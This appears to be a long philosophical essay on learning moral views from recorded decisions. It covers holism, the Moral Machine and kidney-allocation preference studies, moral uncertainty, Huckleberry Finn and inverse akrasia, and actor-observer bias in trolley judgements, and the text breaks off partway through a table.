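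Some philosophers reply that holists have described the reason too briefly. On their view, the whole reason for choosing Ben was that he was sicker *and* could survive the operation, and this whole reason always counts in the same direction. But whole reasons may contain so many facts that the same one hardly ever recurs. Others accept holism but deny that it threatens moral principles, since a principle can include its own exceptions, such as "choose the sicker patient unless the operation would probably be fatal." A middle position, which Cullity and Holton (2018) call weak particularism in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, allows that some features always count in the same direction while others vary. For instance, someone might think that pain always counts against an operation, but that severe illness does not always count in favour of one.

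Anyone interpreting the log has to know whether Ben could have survived the operation before they can tell what the choice of Ben implies for the next patient. They need this fact whether it counts as background, part of the reason or an exception to a principle.

Someone who believes in moral principles can hope to find one in a long and detailed record that fits all the cases, with a manageable number of exceptions. Dancy doesn't expect this, but he thinks a simpler case can show how a feature might well matter in a harder one, though not how it must matter. That is enough to make the simpler case evidence about the harder one. Holism is therefore a good objection to copying the doctor's verdict, but not to learning from it.

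Dancy and his allies typically also deny that any finite formula takes us from the reasons in a case to the verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that this denial makes it unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an act. If he is right, anyone who keeps the idea of a reason must accept some such formula, and a full enough record of cases might reveal part of it.

### The case for leaving context out

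Psychologists often leave context out on purpose. If two imaginary patients differ in only one respect and people favour one of them, that difference must explain why. The people choosing also can't be friends with an imaginary patient, although Rawls excluded hypothetical cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical pair from a kidney study. Patients A and B would each gain 25 years of life. Patient A could work 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B could work 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year.

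Simple cases have these advantages because context is removed before anyone decides, so the arguments for them don't justify leaving context out of the record afterwards. A person who takes the survey sees four facts about each patient, and the researchers know exactly which facts those were. The doctor in the kidney case saw two full medical files and recognised a friend's name. Leaving the friendship out of the log made its influence on the choice harder to detect without reducing it.

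Simple cases also don't always isolate a factor as well as they seem to. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that we cannot always judge an act by adding up fixed weights for its features, because the weight of one feature can depend on the others. Suppose people are 40 percentage points more likely to choose a sicker patient if the patient could survive the operation, and 40 points less likely if the patient could not. If three-quarters of the patients in a survey could survive, the average effect of being sicker is +20 points. This average is correct, but it does not describe the response to any patient in the survey. Researchers can find the pattern by varying illness and survival together, but only if they think to do so.

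Stipulating that everything else is equal does not supply the missing context. In the interviews described in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), patients A and B are alike in every feature not listed. But both could be likely to survive an operation, or both could be likely to die, and a holist will say that this affects whether being sicker counts for or against a patient.

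People also fill in missing details themselves. Szabo and Modgil note that people who hear about the runaway trolley often object that they know nothing about the potential victims. The five might be escaped murderers, and the one a scientist close to a medical breakthrough. Two people who give different answers may have imagined different victims, in which case they need not disagree about morality.

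### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website has a very large collection of such simple cases. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and say what it should do by choosing between two outcomes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Awad and colleagues studied nine factors. Six were characteristics of the potential victims: their number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were humans or pets. The other three were whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two about each of the six characteristics. The software varied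 the remaining three factors at random, which allowed the researchers to estimate the average effect of each factor separately.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over everything else, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The large number of answers makes this estimate very precise, but its precision is not evidence that sparing the young is right. A German government commission had concluded in 2017 that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by age, and the survey does not show that the commission was wrong.

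Awad and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of the Moral Machine. Visitors knew for certain who would die and whether each character was a child, a doctor or a criminal, information no real car could have. The researchers also did not vary whether the characters were relatives or spouses of the person choosing. They had found in earlier work that this made little difference, but only among Americans. So the Moral Machine results don't help with the main difficulty in the kidney case, that the doctor knew one of the patients. Visitors also chose to take part, so they may not have been typical of their countries.

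Visitors seem to have put back some of the missing context. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suppose that this is because people there see rules broken more often and punished less. If so, when shown the same picture of a man crossing against the signal, some visitors saw him as reckless and others as ordinary.

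The software drew most dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so a visitor was extremely unlikely to see the same one twice. The results therefore can't show whether they would have given the same answer the next day.

### The same question on different days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people online which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the facts to make people less likely to recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer. They ran the study twice and analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

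Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, both patients would gain 10 years of life, but one had waited seven years and the other had waited one, was morbidly obese and could work less. Nearly everyone chose the patient who had waited longer, and almost always did so again when the pair was repeated. The other three pairs were meant to be hard. In one from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years, had waited five, had one elderly dependent, was underweight and could work 20 hours a week. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no elderly dependents, was obese and could work 40 hours a week. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

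Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the percentage of times a person made their more frequent choice between two patients. Someone who picked A eight times out of ten was 80% stable, and the lowest possible score was 50%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for each of the three easy pairs, but between 86% and 88% for the hard ones. Only five of the 52 people made the same choice every time for all six pairs.

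These changes were probably not slips. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to revise it less than 2% of the time. There is also no good evidence that they were rushing. For the hard pair just described, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. This suggests that many of these decisions were nearly tied, so unrecorded moods or surroundings could have changed the answer, though Boerstler and colleagues did not establish the cause.

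For a person whose stability is 86%, one answer in favour of A has a likelihood ratio of about 6 (0.86 divided by 0.14) as evidence that they usually favour A. On an easy pair with 99% stability, the ratio is 99. A single log entry such as "Ben over Ana" is a fairly good guide to a person's settled view when the choice was easy and a worse one when it was hard, but the entry doesn't show how hard the choice was.

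The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed about every possible pair of patients. These averages are from the second study, using one of the two kinds of model they tried.

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same person in different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| A simulated person who always follows one fixed rule, in different sessions | 88.6% |

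People's measured agreement with themselves is barely higher than their agreement with strangers, but this comparison understates their consistency. The models of different people used answers from all their sessions, while the models of the same person used far fewer answers, from one session each. Even a simulated person whose judgements never change agrees with itself only 88.6% of the time by this method. Real people score nine points lower, and that gap is a better measure of how much they changed.

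Boerstler and colleagues studied a small group of people, mostly in the United States, who had nothing at stake. Doctors who choose between patients at work might be more consistent, or might be inconsistent for different reasons. A person who sees two patients as equal can also choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their mind, although the difference would still matter to patient B.

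### What a choice between two options leaves out

Researchers who infer moral views from such choices usually make several assumptions. Keswani and colleagues identify three: people's preferences are stable, the researchers have chosen the right kind of model, and people's answers contain only limited random noise. In choosing a model, researchers often also assume that each feature of a patient adds a fixed amount to the patient's priority, which Kagan denied, and that they have all the information the person explicitly used. The last assumption may be true in a survey, but it is plainly false of the kidney log.

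To find out how much these assumptions matter, Keswani and colleagues simulated people with known preferences and tried to recover those preferences from 5 to 50 choices each. The simulated patients had 3 to 15 features. The model predicted people's choices less accurately when it lacked features they relied on, and accuracy fell further as more features were missing. Accuracy also fell when features affected one another's weight. Choosing each question based on earlier answers usually saves time, but the advantage shrank when the model was badly wrong. In some simulations where preferences changed partway through, this method did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse.

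One remedy is to describe the patients more fully. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses scenarios with eight features for each patient, including past serious crimes and the chance that the body will reject the kidney, while Boerstler and colleagues used four or five. But some moral concerns are not about the patients, so longer descriptions of the patients would not capture those concerns.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) analyse concerns that depend partly on how other cases were decided. A doctor choosing whether Ana or Ben gets a kidney, for example, might want the year's kidneys shared fairly between patients from their two towns. If the last nine went to people from Ana's town, the doctor might choose Ben even though Ana is sicker. Researchers could detect this concern for fairness from a full year's log that recorded where patients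 lived, but not from a survey of unrelated imaginary pairs. Flanigan and Si show mathematically that the most extreme concerns of this type cannot be detected at all from choices between pairs, even by researchers who suspect that people have them.

Flanigan and Si also question the assumption that people can always decide. Their model gives a person several priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting family, and totals the support for each option separately. Let s₊ be the total support for Ben and s₋ the total for Ana. The sum s₊ + s₋ measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference s₊ − s₋ measures how far the balance favours Ben. If both totals are 0.01, the person is indifferent, like someone asked whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are 0.4, the person is torn, like someone who must choose between their mother and a thousand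 strangers. Standard models use only the difference, which is zero in both cases, so they predict that both people will choose as if by tossing a coin.

Researchers can learn more by letting people say that they can't decide. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) had already pointed out that earlier work of this kind concentrated on strict preferences, and it studied indecision about who should get a kidney. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. A hospital could benefit in the same way. The doctor had to give the kidney to somebody, but could have written "Ben, but I was torn" or "Ben, on a coin toss". Either would have been more informative than "Ben over Ana", and someone reviewing the decision would treat the two notes quite differently.

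### How the option that every theory favours can lose

Context can also affect how much someone relies on different moral theories. Szabo and Modgil represent this reliance with credences, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A credence can stand for one person's confidence in a theory or for the share of a population that supports it. In a common method for deciding under moral uncertainty, each option gets a score under each theory, and the best option has the highest average score, weighted by credence. Szabo and Modgil extend this method by letting context change the credences separately for each option.

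In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital has time to save only one of two rooms. The country is under military blockade. The left room contains insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, the robot must calculate the consequences of saving each room, while under two-level utilitarianism, it must follow good general rules and calculate only where no rule applies. A rule about saving lives wherever possible covers the patient, but no rule covers the insulin.

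Act utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and two-level utilitarianism with 0.4. The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 where its score depends on a calculation and leave it unchanged where the score depends on a rule. They then rescale the credences for each room to add up to 1. For the insulin, both scores depend on calculation, so the credences become 0.06 and 0.04, and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, only act utilitarianism's score depends on calculation, so the credences become 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

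| | Insulin: credence | Insulin: score | Patient: credence | Patient: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Each theory gives the insulin a higher score than the patient, yet the patient ranks higher overall. This violates the weak Pareto principle, under which the overall ranking should place one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods for combining theories can produce the same violation.

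They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, every department admitted a higher proportion of its female applicants than of its male ones, but the university as a whole admitted a higher proportion of men, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Similarly, the patient wins here because most of the weight for that room goes to the theory that gives high scores to both rooms.

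The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that the robot should save the patient. If we use the same credences for both rooms, the insulin wins by exactly 1 point, whatever the credences are. The reversal therefore requires giving the theories different weights for different rooms. It also depends on where each theory's scale begins. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, making them 4 and 3, the insulin still leads by the same margin under that theory, but the weighted averages become 4 for the insulin and 3 for the patient. We therefore need an argument for where to put the zero on each scale before we can rely on the result.

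The comparison with Berkeley doesn't supply that argument. To find out whether departments treated women unfairly, we should look at the figures for each department, because the overall figure mixes their decisions with the applicants' own choices. By analogy, when the theories agree about the two rooms, we have at least as much reason to distrust the combined score as to distrust their agreement.

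The robot doubts its forecast that the blockade will last, and it is more natural to treat this as a reason to lower the scores that depend on the forecast than as a reason to lower its credence in a theory. If we halve both scores for the insulin, they become 0.5 and 2. With the original credences, the insulin then averages 1.1 and the patient 1.2, so the patient scores higher. This does not violate the weak Pareto principle, because the theories now disagree, with two-level utilitarianism giving the patient 3 and the insulin only 2. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust credences by their formulas, or that anyone ought to.

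A recorded decision that conflicts with a moral rule doesn't necessarily mean that the person who made it rejected the rule. Suppose a hospital has two rules for allocating kidneys, and both put Ana ahead of Ben. A doctor chooses Ben, and the record contains only "Ben over Ana". The doctor may have rejected both rules, or may have accepted both but distrusted the forecast they relied on of how long Ana would live with a new kidney.

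## Can a decision be sounder than the judgement its maker professes?

People who act against their own professed judgement usually seem to have fallen short of it, but sometimes the act may be right and the judgement mistaken. Philosophers discussing this possibility nearly always cite Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), set along the Mississippi in the 1830s or 1840s, when slavery was legal in Missouri.

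Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, has run away from his violent father. Jim, a Black man, has run away from his owner, Miss Watson, because he overheard that she was going to sell him down the river. Huck promises not to tell anyone, and they travel together on a raft. In chapter 16 they think they are close to Illinois, where Jim expects to be free. Jim's excitement makes Huck realise that he is helping a slave escape. Huck's conscience torments him, and he asks himself what Miss Watson ever did to him that he should treat her so badly. Jim then says he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, and will get an abolitionist to steal the children if their owner won't sell. Huck is so horrified that he decides to report Jim, and at once he feels "light as a feather".

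Huck sets off for the shore in a canoe, pretending to scout ahead. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but keeps going. Two armed men hunting for runaway slaves then ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says "He's white." He keeps them away from the raft by leading them to believe that the man is his father and has smallpox.

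Huck goes back to the raft feeling that he has done wrong. But he thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he resolves to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest. His professed judgement is that he ought to have turned Jim in, but he decided to protect him. Almost every reader agrees with the decision. What produced it determines whether it was sounder than the judgement or only luckier.

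### Sympathy against a bad morality

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) introduced the episode to philosophers. Bennett sees a conflict between Huck's morality, meaning the principles Huck sincerely accepts, and his sympathy, meaning fellow feeling of any kind. He notices that all the reasons are on the side of morality. When his conscience troubles him, Huck reasons that he knew Jim was running away and could have told somebody, and that the owner of Jim's children had never done him any harm. On the side of sympathy there is only feeling. Jim's words make Huck feel sick, but Huck never thinks that friendship gives Jim a claim on him, or that nobody can own a person.

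If this is right, Huck's decision expresses no moral judgement. It came from a feeling that happened to favour the right act, and such feelings can just as easily favour the wrong one. Bennett describes a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she gave in to her sympathy, she would hold on to him, which might well be wrong.

Bennett nevertheless thinks that people should check their principles against their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But Bennett refuses to give sympathy a "blank cheque". He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that a soldier sickened by particular incidents in it would have been right not to let them change his principles. Bennett doesn't offer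 a rule for deciding when sympathy should win. His two cases suggest that one would be hard to find, since both men are horrified by what they see in a war and the difference between them, for Bennett, is a prior view about which principle was sound.

Others see a closer connection between Huck's feelings and morality. In *Huck Finn the Inverse Akratic*, Kleist (2008) uses the psychologist Martin Hoffman's work to link Huck's powerful empathy to a principle of justice, and concludes that Huck acts virtuously.

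### Acting for reasons one does not recognise

In 1999 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder called Huck's lie a case of inverse akrasia. Like an ordinary akratic person, Huck acts against his own judgement of what is best, but his judgement is mistaken and the act is better. Holton points out in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that inverse akrasia can happen for uninteresting reasons. A man who thinks he ought to kill his neighbour but doesn't because he is afraid of prison is an inverse akratic.

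Arpaly and Schroeder go further and claim that Huck acts for the right moral reasons. They think he can't betray Jim because, over weeks of travelling together, he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. Arpaly later added that the belief that he is doing right is not "anywhere in his head". Holton calls this combination moral blindsight. People with blindsight respond to objects that they say they cannot see, and on Arpaly's account Huck responds to a moral fact without being aware that he has noticed one.

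If Arpaly is right, Huck's decision is evidence against his professed judgement, because he was more likely to find himself unable to betray Jim if betraying him was wrong. The professed judgement is itself very weak evidence. Twain recalled that when he was a schoolboy in Missouri, nobody in his hearing criticised slavery, and that preachers taught that God approved of it. A boy raised like this would say that slavery was right whether or not it was, so his saying so has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and even a decision that is not very reliable can be better evidence.

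Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, denies that Huck's act has moral worth, which roughly means that he deserves credit for having acted rightly. Her argument has three premises:

1. An act lacks moral worth if the agent does the right thing by accident.
2. People do something of a certain kind by accident if they have no idea that they are doing something of that kind.
3. Huck has no idea that protecting Jim is right.

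It follows that Huck does the right thing by accident and his act lacks moral worth. Someone with good motives can still do the right thing by accident. In one of Johnson King's examples, I promise to come to your concert at a coffee shop and then forget. I go there at the right time anyway, because I want coffee and the shop gives most of its profits to charity. My motive is admirable, but I keep my promise by accident.

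Holton answers a later version of the argument by attacking the second premise. To turn left on a bicycle without skidding, you have to lean left, which you normally do by briefly turning the handlebars to the right. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so it is not an accident.

Cyclists' steering is sounder than their judgement about how they steer. Most will tell you that they turn left by turning the handlebars left, but you would learn more by filming their hands. By contrast, the person who forgot the promise would have gone to the coffee shop anyway, so going there is no evidence that the promise was made. Behaviour counts as evidence when it depends on the facts that make it correct, and being unaware of this dependence need not weaken it. However, we know that cyclists steer correctly because we can see where the bicycle goes, and nobody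 can check Huck's decision in that way.

Deserving credit is also different from providing evidence. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that an act is right by more than accident only if the agent is also disposed to act rightly in other circumstances. This seems too strict as a condition for credit. Someone who dives into a dangerous river to save a poodle deserves credit even if they would not have dived in for a Great Dane. But the strength of the evidence does depend on what the agent would do in other circumstances, including whether Huck would have lied just as readily if protecting Jim had been wrong.

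### Was Huck sure that he was doing wrong?

All these readings assume that when Huck lied, he believed he ought to tell the truth. Holton doubts this. He accepts that moral blindsight is possible, but thinks it would be rare and that Huck is not an example. Cyclists fail to notice what they do with the handlebars because it happens so fast, whereas Huck notices himself planning to betray Jim and then failing to. Huck also knows that he and Jim trust each other, which should give him some inkling that protecting Jim is in some way good. Self-deception is an unlikely explanation, because people normally deceive themselves to look better, and Huck would be doing it to look worse.

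Holton instead reads Huck as confused. In the novel, once Jim calls after him, Huck is no longer certain whether he is glad he set out. For his 1895–96 reading tour, Twain added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Twain introduced the reading as a story about a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience".

Twain wrote these additions about ten years after the novel, and he may have come to see Huck differently by then. The novel also has Huck say, back on the raft, that he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton suggests that "wrong" here means only what Huck's conscience calls wrong. That is possible, but nothing in the sentence requires it. Still, the hesitation was in the novel from the start, and Holton's reading explains it better than one in which Huck has a settled belief and is too weak to act on it. If Holton is right, Huck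 was not even akratic, because he had no judgement of what was best when he spoke. On the raft he professed a judgement he had held an hour earlier and then lost, so an observer who took it as a report of what he thought at the time of his decision would be misled.

Some people have thought of conscience as a source of moral knowledge. Cardinal Newman, for instance, took it to be an echo of God's voice. Holton interprets Twain as treating it only as a monitor, which compares what a person does with whatever moral codes that person has picked up, which may be inconsistent. In the additions to the 1896 version, Huck tells his conscience that it is keeping him awake for saving Jim, and would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up. His conscience could have troubled him for giving Jim up only if he had also absorbed a standard on which betraying Jim was wrong. Holton takes this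 as further evidence that what Huck's heart told him already seemed moral to him.

A conscience that complains whatever you do provides no evidence about what is right. Huck was therefore entitled to ignore his guilt about the lie, but not to conclude, as he did on the raft, that he might as well give up trying to do right. Twain doubted that people would be better off without a conscience. In one of his stories, the narrator kills his conscience and then murders 38 people in two weeks.

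Holton also questions whether sympathy and moral belief are as separate as Bennett supposes. Bennett thought that Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, felt sympathy for his victims but overruled it on principle, and suffered severe stomach pains as a result. Holton points out that Himmler called it a crime to worry about the victims in the very speech Bennett quotes, and that he was already writing about the pains in 1928. Holton suggests that sympathy normally produces moral belief much as sight produces belief about what is in front of us. We can resist the belief, as we do when we have measured two lines and know that one only looks longer, but the appearance remains. On this view, Huck's reluctance was a moral appearance in Huemer's sense, even though he could not have defended it.

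### The Aristotelian objection

In 2012 James Montmarquet criticised Bennett and Arpaly, partly on Aristotelian grounds, for using Huck to support a way of appraising people that gives so little weight to their own judgements. Huck lacks the practical wisdom that Aristotle thought full virtue requires, which includes understanding what one should do and why.

Aristotle's own example of someone who does well by going back on a decision is Neoptolemus, a young warrior in a play by Sophocles. Odysseus persuades him to trick Philoctetes out of his bow to help defeat Troy. Neoptolemus gets the bow, but he is ashamed, confesses and eventually returns it. Arpaly and Schroeder classify his confession as inverse akrasia. But as Holton explains, Aristotle says that Neoptolemus had given up the belief that he should lie, and praises him for choosing what was honourable. Neoptolemus knew all along that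 lying was dishonourable.

The Aristotelian objection mainly concerns how much credit Huck deserves, but it also affects how useful his decision is as evidence. Neoptolemus could have told us what was wrong with the trick, and we could have applied his answer to other tricks. Huck's decision came with no explanation, so even if it was sound, it is hard to say what Huck got right.

### How much had Huck understood?

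Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, thinks Huck understood rather little. Near the end of the novel, Jim is a prisoner on a farm. Huck could easily free him, but goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer, who wants to act out an escape like the ones in adventure stories. They keep Jim locked in a cabin with rats and snakes for three weeks. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, and when it nearly breaks his teeth, Huck remarks on how well it worked. In chapter 16 itself, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children, but shows no sympathy for the children.

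Clarke concludes that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he may have sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. That would explain the lie just as well as Arpaly's suggestion that Huck recognised Jim as a person. When Jim later gives up his chance to escape so that a doctor can treat Tom's wounded leg, Huck decides that Jim is "white inside". This lets him admire Jim and still believe in slavery.

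The cruelty at the farm is weaker evidence than Clarke takes it to be. He reads these chapters as an allegory of how white Americans treated freed slaves after the Civil War, and if Twain was writing allegory, he may have cared less about keeping Huck's psychology consistent. But chapter 16 is enough to support Clarke's main point. Huck's decision was evidence against "I ought to turn Jim in", and much weaker evidence against "Slavery is permissible", which Huck never stopped believing.

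In *Moral agency under oppression*, Hirji (2024) raises a different doubt about what Huck had noticed. Huck must have seen other enslaved people laugh, suffer and love one another without being moved to help them. Jim impressed him by being loyal, kind and caring towards him. But Jim was a grown man who had no other friend available and whose life depended on a 13-year-old's goodwill. Hirji argues that Jim's oppression had shaped his friendliness to suit white people, which made it poor evidence of his humanity. If Jim had been angry and demanded respect, he would have been no less a person, but Huck would probably not have protected him.

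Hirji is probably right about the angry Jim, but Huck still had good evidence. Jim's plan to work until he could buy his family's freedom had nothing to do with pleasing Huck, who hated it. Later Huck heard Jim grieving at night and concluded that Jim cared for his family as much as white people cared for theirs. Huck responded to the part of the evidence that was easy to like. So if he can't bring himself to betray someone, that may be a sign that betrayal would be wrong, but if he betrays an angry stranger without a qualm, that is hardly any sign that betrayal was right.

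### When the professed judgement wins

In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller considers the opposite case, in which Huck cares about Jim just as much as in the novel but exercises self-control and turns him in. Huck follows his considered judgement, acts against what he cares about most deeply, and does wrong. Rudy-Hiller calls this inverse enkrasia (enkrasia is acting in line with one's judgement). In another example, an admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand believes that selfishness is a virtue but is habitually generous. One day she notices the inconsistency, summons her willpower and scornfully refuses to help a local charity.

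Rudy-Hiller uses these cases against the theory that people are responsible only for acts that express what they truly care about, since Huck and the Rand admirer both seem blameworthy. A defender of the theory could reply that a boy who turns in his friend must care about slavery at least a little. Rudy-Hiller answers that a rule can influence people who don't care about it. For example, someone who has kept kosher since childhood may one day realise that she doesn't care about the rules.

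Inverse enkrasia can also mislead observers. If Huck had turned Jim in and said that it was right, his action would have matched his stated judgement, and he would have looked like a boy of firm principle. But when people force themselves to do what they judge right, the action only reflects that judgement, so counting both would count the same evidence twice. The reluctance they overcame might have been better evidence, but it would be missing from a record of the decision. People with very strong wills will seldom make a decision sounder than their professed judgement, because they seldom let anything else influence what they do.

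This doesn't mean that people's deepest cares are a good guide to what is right. Someone may believe in fairness but, deep down, care only about their friends.

### A sound heart or a weak will?

Suppose the doctor with one kidney to give concludes that Ana should have it and that friendship must not count. The doctor picks up the phone to arrange Ana's operation, thinks of Ben, can't go through with it and gives him the kidney instead. Most people would call this favouritism. Yet Huck did much the same when he resolved to do what he thought was right, thought of his friend and couldn't go through with it.

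We judge Huck differently because we already know that slavery is wrong. That is a good reason to approve of what he did, but we can't learn anything about slavery from his reluctance, because we used what we know about slavery to decide that the reluctance was sound. The story also can't show that such reluctance is generally a good guide, because philosophers chose it for its happy result. Arpaly and Schroeder's other main example is Oskar Schindler, who saved Jewish workers from the Nazis, and everyone knows the right answer in advance there too. To find out how reliable reluctance is, we would also have to count cases where it turned out badly, such as parents who couldn't hand a screaming child to a doctor.

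Suppose that people who believe they have a duty are unable to carry it out 30% of the time when the act would be wrong, and 20% of the time when it is their duty. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. If judgements of this kind are correct nine times out of ten, being unable to act on one raises the probability that it is mistaken from 10% to about 14%. If the person learned their morality in a place where such judgements are wrong half the time, the probability rises from 50% to 60%. So how seriously Huck should have taken his reluctance depends on how far he should have trusted the morality he learned in Missouri.

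Joshi (2017) argues that a person's total evidence determines both what it is rational for them to believe and what it is rational for them to intend, and that it is never rational to believe you ought to do something without intending to do it. If Huck's evidence made it rational to protect Jim, it also made it irrational to believe that he ought to turn him in. On this account, Huck's mistake was in what he believed, and his action was fine. Joshi also distinguishes a person's evidence from what the person takes it to show. Huck could have had excellent evidence that Jim was nobody's property without realising that it was evidence of that.

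Joshi stipulates the details of the case and does not claim to describe Twain's Huck. But Huck's evidence also included what nearly every adult he knew had told him. If that outweighed what he had seen of Jim, then on Joshi's theory his belief was rational and his lie was not. The theory implies that the belief and the action could not both have been rational, but it does not determine which was irrational.

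Huck's belief was probably at fault. The testimony of so many people would normally be strong evidence, but these people had learned their views from one another, and many of them profited from slavery. Huck also knew that not everyone agreed. He knew about the free states and the abolitionists who helped slaves reach them, and he had heard his father rage about a Black man from Ohio who was allowed to vote. Clarke points out that abolitionists worked in towns a short boat trip from Huck's home, and that Huck could have asked them why they thought slavery was wrong. Clarke doesn't blame a boy of Huck's age and upbringing for failing to see that it was, but does fault him for never asking. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to discover that their moral assumptions are mistaken.

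Yet conscious deliberation led Huck to set off in the canoe to report Jim. All the arguments he considered favoured doing so. More thought about what he owed Miss Watson would only have strengthened his resolve, but thinking about whether she could rightfully own Jim could have helped him.

Hinchman (2013) distinguishes abandoning a judgement out of confusion or forgetfulness, which is not reasoning, from abandoning it out of reasonable mistrust of oneself, which can be. Huck mistrusts himself a good deal, but on the raft he blames his upbringing only for leaving him too weak to do right. He never suspects that it taught him the wrong idea of what is right.

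Huck could have begun to suspect this without consulting anyone, by comparing the judgement he was about to act on with others he held. Clarke notes that Huck strongly disapproved of selling slaves in ways that split up their families. Huck also knew that Miss Watson had been about to sell Jim away from his wife and children. Clarke thinks this is why Huck's conscience didn't trouble him when he first promised to keep Jim's secret, and that he had forgotten it by chapter 16. If he had remembered it in the canoe, he could have stated a reason for the lie and defended it, even by the standards he had grown up with.

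## Do people judge their own acts differently from the same acts by others?

If the doctor thinks giving Ben the kidney was fine and the observer thinks it was wrong, one simple explanation is that people judge themselves more leniently than they judge others. The doctor might have condemned a colleague who did the same thing. Researchers have tested for this difference by asking people to judge the same act, done either by themselves or by someone else. They have also compared what people judge acceptable with what they say they would do, and what people say they would do with what they actually do.

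### "You" at the switch, or "John"

Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, gave undergraduates the switch version of the trolley dilemma. Of the students who read that "you" were standing beside the switch, 65% said it was permissible for "you" to throw it, compared with 90% of those who read the same story about "John". The students seemed stricter with themselves than with John, but a later attempt to replicate this result failed.

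Cova, Strickland and colleagues organised the replication and reported it in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018). Twenty teams repeated 40 experiments from experimental philosophy, a field that uses data to test claims philosophers rely on, and judged that 31 had replicated. Nadelhoffer and Feltz's experiment, which the organisers had picked at random, was one of the nine that had not.

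The organisers told teams to recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. A replication of that size has about a 5% chance of missing a true gap of 25 points, and about a 97.5% chance of not finding a gap in the original direction if there is none. The failure is therefore roughly 20 times as probable if there is no gap as if the gap is 25 points. The failure is much weaker evidence against a gap of five or ten points, which such a replication could easily miss.

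Cova and colleagues classed this experiment as one of four that changed something external to the case people were judging. Three of the four, including this one, failed to replicate, although one of those three replication teams departed from the original procedure. The fourth replicated an original result of no effect. Cova and colleagues warn against treating any single replication as final, and most of their teams tested online workers, whereas the original researchers had tested students. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the experiment.

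### Jim and the captain

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether professional philosophers would show the same bias. They used a case of Bernard Williams's in which Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain tells Jim that if he kills one villager himself, the others will go free, and if he refuses, all twenty will die. Some participants read about Jim, and others read the same story about "you". Participants then said whether Jim, or "you", had a moral obligation to shoot the one villager.

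Tobia and colleagues put this question to 40 undergraduates and to 62 philosophers at a conference. They also gave the trolley case to 49 philosophers, to compare their answers with those of Nadelhoffer and Feltz's students.

| Question | Who answered | "Yes" for "you" | "Yes" for Jim or John |
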